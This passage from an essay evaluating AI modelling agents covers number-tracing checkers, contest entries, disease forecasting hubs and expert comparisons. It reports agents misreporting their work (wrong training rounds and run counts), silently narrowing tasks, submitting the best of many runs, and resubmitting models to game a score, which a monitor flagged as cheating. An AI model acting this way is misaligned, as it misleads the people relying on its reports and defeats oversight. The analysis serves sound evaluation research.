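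Human researchers make this kind of mistake too. The *Sci-Mind* table that has baseline scores in the wrong columns also gives human experts 7.91 for rigour, 7.42 for practicality and 8.92 for result analysis. In the MM-Agent paper, 7.91 is the human teams' overall score for 2021 to 2024, while 7.42 and 8.92 are their 2025 scores for rigour and practicality. *Sci-Mind* concludes that its agent's advantage over people is greatest in practicality, where the agent scored 9.15. The human teams actually scored 8.79 for practicality in 2021 to 2024 and 8.92 in 2025. With the correct numbers for 2021 to 2024, the agent's advantage is greatest in rigour and smallest in practicality.

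Searching the files for a number does not catch such mistakes, because the number is there. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, a simple search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. It also accepted 88% of numbers that the researchers had deliberately made slightly wrong, because large sets of files contain so many values.

Their checker therefore compares the words around a number in the paper with the label of each matching result in the files. The score is

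(shared words) / √(words around the number × distinct words in both places together).

Suppose a sentence about the carbon stored in paper products has 16 relevant words. A four-word result label that shares three words with the sentence scores 3/√(16 × 17) = 0.18 and passes the threshold of 0.12. A label for roof beams that shares only two words scores 2/√(16 × 18) = 0.118 and just fails. The checker then repeats the search with up to ten nearby values and certifies the original number only if it scores higher than nearly all of them, or all of them if there are ten.

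Of the 85 results the checker certified, 78 came from the right source. It accepted seven of the 53 unsupported numbers, while Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, accepted 19. However, the checker certifies only about a third of the numbers that do come from the right source, so a number it fails to certify is not necessarily wrong. Organisers of a modelling contest could use it to approve some numbers and have people check the rest.

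### What stronger agents still get wrong

The PMCM study tested 2025 models in a fixed procedure, whereas current agents can run a program, inspect the output and try again. On TB-MathModel's dragon-dance problem, Wu and colleagues found that twelve models gave the correct speed limit where an award-winning student paper had it wrong. That would be hard to do without a working simulation. The PMCM code scores of 2 or 3 out of 10 are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

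Agents still have trouble finishing long tasks. In early tests, Lee and colleagues found that agents often stopped before completing a submission, so the researchers relaunched them up to five times. Each paper was graded four times. Papers passed the integrity check in 90 of the 540 resulting judgments, but in 86 of those 90 the paper still lacked something required.

The more common problem is that the paper does not match the work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues broke the integrity check into its criteria and found that papers failed 52% of those on whether the text matched the code, 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced, and only 1% of those designed to catch results typed directly into the code. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine.

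The headline failure rate makes the agents look worse than their results on individual criteria do. The judge checked each paper against about 18 integrity criteria and failed it if it missed any of them. If its mistakes were independent, an agent that met 90% of the criteria would pass on only about 15% of its papers. Across all the papers, the judge marked about 20% of the criteria as failed.

The newest agents also did much better than the rest. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers, Claude also found the fewest faults in the ones by OpenAI's agents. It passed 12 of the 30, twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, so the exact pass rates depend heavily on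 the grader.

The automatic checker's results were similar. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 8% to 17% of the other agents'. Some of this gap may be due to how the agents kept their files, although Alfaqeeh and colleagues believe it reflects how traceable the numbers are, because the checker seemed to work equally well for every agent. A checker that recognised only a third of each agent's traceable numbers could not have certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's, so it must work better on the OpenAI agents' files, perhaps because their labels are clearer.

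A report can also be unsound because it answers a different question from the one asked. Lee and colleagues found that agents narrowed the task without being asked, checked their own work too leniently and seldom revised earlier decisions. In a forestry report, an agent might model only one species because a mixed forest was difficult, then give advice for the whole forest. A careful reader could catch this if the report described the model accurately.

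Some misleading results would pass every check on where a number came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result, with little or no mention of the others. If the results of 20 equivalent runs follow a bell curve, the best will average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. If an agent simulated random forest fires 20 times and reported the highest carbon total, the number would be a real output of the right program, but it would lead the forest manager to expect too much carbon.

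The 2026 studies provide the least evidence about whether assumptions are realistic. Lee and colleagues' agents started from a published paper, with its code, data and some fixed experimental settings, so they had fewer assumptions to choose than a contest team does. Tracing a number to its run also doesn't show whether the experiment was sound. If an agent used growth rates from the wrong climate in the forestry problem, its code could still run, its model could still answer the question and every number could still come from the right run. Someone would have to compare the predicted growth with measurements from real trees to find the mistake.

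## Real contest entries and measured outcomes

A research group can test a modelling agent outside its own benchmark by entering the agent in a real contest, where the judges have no stake in the study. The group can also measure how well a solution works, for example by comparing a forecast with what later happened.

### Two Finalist teams

Liu and colleagues turned MM-Agent into a public "modeling copilot". They report that it helped two undergraduate teams become Finalists in the 2025 MCM/ICM, in the top 2.0% of 27,456 teams. They repeat the claim in the abstract of their NeurIPS paper.

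This result has one clear advantage over the benchmark scores, because COMAP's own judges chose the Finalists. But the entrants were students using a tool, and three students can correct a lot of mistakes in four days. The paper's main text does not describe what the students asked the tool to do or how much of its output they kept. It reports no control group of similar teams without the tool. It also omits how many teams used the tool, and the result is hard to interpret without that number.

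Suppose the tool has no effect and every team has a 2% chance of becoming a Finalist. If *n* teams use it and their results are independent, the probability that at least two become Finalists is

1 − 0.98^*n* − 0.02*n* × 0.98^(*n* − 1).

| Teams using the tool | Chance of at least two Finalists |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 6.0% |
| 50 | 26% |
| 100 | 60% |

Luck is a very poor explanation for the two Finalists if only two teams used the tool, but if 100 teams did, two is exactly the average we would expect from a tool that had no effect. Groups that large do enter. BNBU, a university in China, entered 190 teams in the same contest and had two Finalists and one Outstanding team.

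The 2% figure is also an average over all teams, and strong teams are more likely to become Finalists. Students who work with a research group's tool may be more experienced than most. If each assisted team had a 10% chance without the tool, ten such teams would produce at least two Finalists 26% of the time.

Even if the number of teams were known, the success rate might still be very uncertain. Two Finalists out of 20 would be a success rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 32%. A randomised trial would be better, but Finalists are so rare that it would need about 1,140 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. Counting all teams with at least an Honorable Mention would be more practical, because about 160 teams per group would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 45%.

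Such a trial would still measure students with MM-Agent against students with whatever other AI tools they chose, since the contest allows those too.

### COMAP's rules on AI

The newest policy on AI, from COMAP (2025), covers translation software, mathematics software and code completion as well as language models. Teams may use these tools in any part of their work, but they must:

- cite each tool in the report and state what they used it for
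- check the tool's output and citations, and correct any errors
- make sure that the output does not plagiarise other sources
- add a "Report on Use of AI Tools" after the 25-page solution.

This extra report has no page limit. COMAP's examples include the exact wording of each query and the complete output, although a short statement is enough when a team used AI for translation. COMAP warns that it will take action against submissions that teams probably prepared with undisclosed AI.

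COMAP's policy is to advise caution when using AI to choose and build models, write code, interpret results and draw conclusions, all of which MM-Agent does. A team that let MM-Agent do most of the modelling would go against this advice, but COMAP sets no limit on how much AI a team may use.

An earlier COMAP policy (2025) was probably in force when the two assisted teams competed. Its examples also include queries and complete outputs. If the teams followed those examples, their disclosure reports would show what MM-Agent contributed. Publishing the reports would be an easy way to find out how much of the modelling the students did.

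Other contests have become stricter about AI. AtCoder, which runs programming contests, was concerned that people could use AI to generate many candidate programs automatically and pick the best, which would make results depend mainly on computing power (*Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC*). *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* goes further and bans generative AI from short rounds, with a few exceptions such as translating the problem. One reason is that people who pay for more expensive AI plans can make more attempts. A modelling team could similarly generate 50 reports and submit the one that an LLM judge scores highest.

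### Entering an agent on its own

Researchers would need COMAP's permission to test an agent without student help, because COMAP accepts entries only from student teams and expects the students to develop the substantive analysis. An ordinary entry that disclosed its AI use would also not be blinded, because the judges would learn from the report on AI use who wrote the paper.

With permission, the test could work as follows:

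1. Before the contest, the researchers register the agent's version, its budget, the number of reports it will write and the rule for choosing which ones to submit.
2. The agent receives the problem when the students do and works without human help.
3. COMAP gives each agent report a control number like those on student papers, and withholds every team's report on AI use until the judging is over.
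4. The judges know that some papers come from agents, but not which. After deciding the awards, they guess which papers those were.
5. The researchers publish the result of every attempt, including any that produced no report.

The guesses in step 4 would show whether the blinding worked. COMAP could leave the agents' papers out of its award quotas, so that no student team loses a place to an agent.

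Registering the number of attempts prevents the problem with the assisted teams. If an agent has a 2% chance of becoming a Finalist with each report, a developer who enters 50 reports has a 64% chance of at least one Finalist to announce. Entering many reports could also trigger COMAP's plagiarism checks, because its software compares papers with each other and several reports by one agent might look like copies. COMAP and the researchers would have to agree in advance how to handle this.

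Submitting five reports on each of the six problems would make 30 entries and cost $3,000 at the usual $100 registration fee. About 31% of student papers earn at least an Honorable Mention, so an agent at the level of the average team would earn about nine such awards, with only about a 2% chance of earning 15 or more. Thirty entries could therefore show that an agent is clearly better than the average team, but they could not reliably show that it belongs among the Finalists.

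The judges' comments would help explain the awards. Under its *MCM/ICM Feedback Pilot Program* (2026), COMAP planned to give about 35% of teams, chosen at random, reports based on their judges' comments. If COMAP provided such reports for all the agents' papers and a sample of students' papers, researchers could see whether judges objected to the model, the writing or a missing requirement.

A blinded entry would also avoid the contamination and biased selection that affect the comparisons with old papers, though the judges still would not run any code.

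### Agents against researchers' ideas

Studies in other fields have compared AI agents with experts by measuring whether their solutions work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used the task of training a fault out of a language model. The ten faults included deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

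Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes and received the method's scores on three to five benchmarks. Each score is the share of the gap to full marks that the method closed, as in TB-MathModel's index, so an improvement from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5.

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which favours methods that help on every benchmark. With two benchmarks, shares of 0.5 and 0.08 give √(0.5 × 0.08) = 0.2, compared with an ordinary average of 0.29. A method scores zero if it leaves even one benchmark unimproved. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

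For the human side of the comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven faults. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and tested it with three random seeds.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. For five agents, that is 32 hours of work, which would cost about $130 in model calls at the study's rate of $4 an hour, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours at $150 an hour.

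The agents had an important advantage because they saw their scores and could try again, while the researchers had one attempt and no feedback. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Some of the ideas for those faults might have needed only a small change, such as gentler training, which an agent could have made on its next attempt.

The agents also had about 150 scored methods to choose from, while the researchers had about four ideas per fault. By luck alone, the best of 150 equally good methods would score, on average, about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four about 1.0. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

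They tested the ideas themselves more fairly in another experiment, starting 30 runs from the human ideas and letting the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups had the same feedback and reached similar scores. Starting from the human ideas therefore seems to have given the agents little advantage, but the experiment does not show how well the researchers would have done with 150 attempts.

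Agents can also exploit a measured score. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues excluded the flagged methods and also used a benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method for each of the ten faults also improved on the untrained model on that benchmark, so the gains were not limited to the scores the agents were trying to raise.

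### Forecasts before and after the event

Forecasting is closer to contest modelling, since the forecaster must choose a model of how a disease spreads and use it to calculate future numbers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates a hub to which dozens of expert teams submit weekly forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions. The forecasts cover 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. The hub combines them into an ensemble, which has historically been the standard to beat.

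The forecasts consist of ranges, and the scoring rewards narrow ranges that contain the outcome. Suppose a team gives an 80% chance that admissions will be between 100 and 200. The penalty starts at the width of the range, 100. If 210 people are admitted, the forecast misses by 10, which adds (2/0.2) × 10 = 100, for a total of 200. The weighted interval score combines the penalties for several ranges with the error of the median forecast, and lower scores are better.

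*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes forecasting programs and improves them through repeated trials. The researchers tested it on the 2024–25 season, which had largely ended by then. Its average error was 26, compared with 29 for the CDC ensemble, a reduction of 11% when calculated from unrounded figures.

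However, the two sides had different data. Hospital figures often change as late reports arrive. The expert teams had only the early figures when they made their forecasts, while the AI system used the corrected ones. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much the latest available figure later changed:

| Later change in the latest figure | AI's error relative to the CDC ensemble |
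|---|---|
| At most 1% | Equal |
| 1% to 5% | 8% lower |
| 5% to 10% | 5% lower |
| 10% to 25% | 10% lower |
| More than 25% | 31% lower |

The nine combinations of state and week with the largest data revisions, out of 1,430, account for 20% of the AI's total lead. Bracher and Funk conclude that the revisions explain virtually all of the lead. The results for the middle groups allow for a small real advantage, but the AI also had better data there. Matching the CDC ensemble without the leak would still be impressive.

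The next season provided a better test. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report entering AI-written models in the live 2025–26 forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Google Research began submitting weekly flu forecasts in November 2025 and joined the COVID-19 and RSV hubs later. CDC (2026) lists Google's flu forecasts alongside those of the expert teams.

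Martinson and colleagues report that their combined forecast consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles. According to Google Research's *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, the combined forecast had the best average accuracy over the season for all three diseases. Bracher and Funk also note that it topped all three leaderboards. Nicholas Reich, who runs the flu and COVID-19 leaderboards, is one of Martinson's co-authors, but this matters little for the result because a fixed formula produces the scores.

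The live result is much stronger evidence than the retrospective one because no one could use data that did not yet exist. It also compares the AI with the combined work of many expert groups, which is harder to beat than a typical individual forecaster. But it covers only one season, and forecasters' relative performance can change a lot from year to year. The system had also changed from selecting one model to combining several, so the live success does not confirm the earlier 11% figure. Everyone faced the same weekly deadlines, but the hubs do not equalise how much time or computing power forecasters use.

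Contest organisers could use the same approach for problems that ask for a prediction, for example by scoring forecasts of Olympic medals after the Games. But an agent working on an old problem may have the same advantage as the retrospective forecasts if it can find later data online.

### Time limits and expert preference

The time allowed can also determine whether agents or human experts score higher. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *RE-Bench* (2024), using seven machine learning engineering tasks that a program can score and 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With a total of two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

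Those agents used 2024 models, so the results are a poor guide to who would win at the end of 2026. But the reversal is another reason to report scores at several time limits, since testing only at two hours or only at 32 would not have shown it.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses expert preference instead of a measured outcome. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations set tasks based on their own work and produced the documents or other products those tasks required. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the expert's work with an AI's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as equal to or better than the expert in just under half of the comparisons.

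This method suits open-ended tasks because graders can give credit for a clear explanation or a sensible choice that a formula can't measure. It also compares AI with people more directly than separate rubric scores do. But an expert may prefer a report with a serious calculation error, and a recognisable AI writing style could undermine the blinding.

### What a measurable task leaves out

Researchers may have to narrow a task a great deal before they can measure the outcome. In the forestry problem, for example, no one can check a 100-year carbon forecast until the next century. Researchers could instead give students and agents old records of tree growth and ask them to predict later measurements that neither group could look up. A program could then calculate the errors. The table compares this with other ways to test the same problem.

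| Test | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded contest entry | Whether experienced judges value the whole report | Errors in code or data that are not visible in the report |
| Prediction of known but hidden measurements | Whether the growth model fits real trees | Whether the advice balances carbon against wildlife and recreation |
| Forecast of next year's growth | The same, without any risk of leaked answers | Slow changes that matter over 100 years |
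| Blinded choice by forest managers | Which report they would rather use | Whether the plan they prefer would store more carbon |

Several of these tests could use the same reports. Each student team and agent would write full advice for the forest manager and submit growth predictions in a fixed format. Forest managers would choose between pairs of reports without seeing the prediction scores, and researchers would check how often the managers chose the report with the more accurate predictions. If the managers did so only about half the time, their preferences would not indicate which growth model was more accurate, even if they agreed closely with each other.
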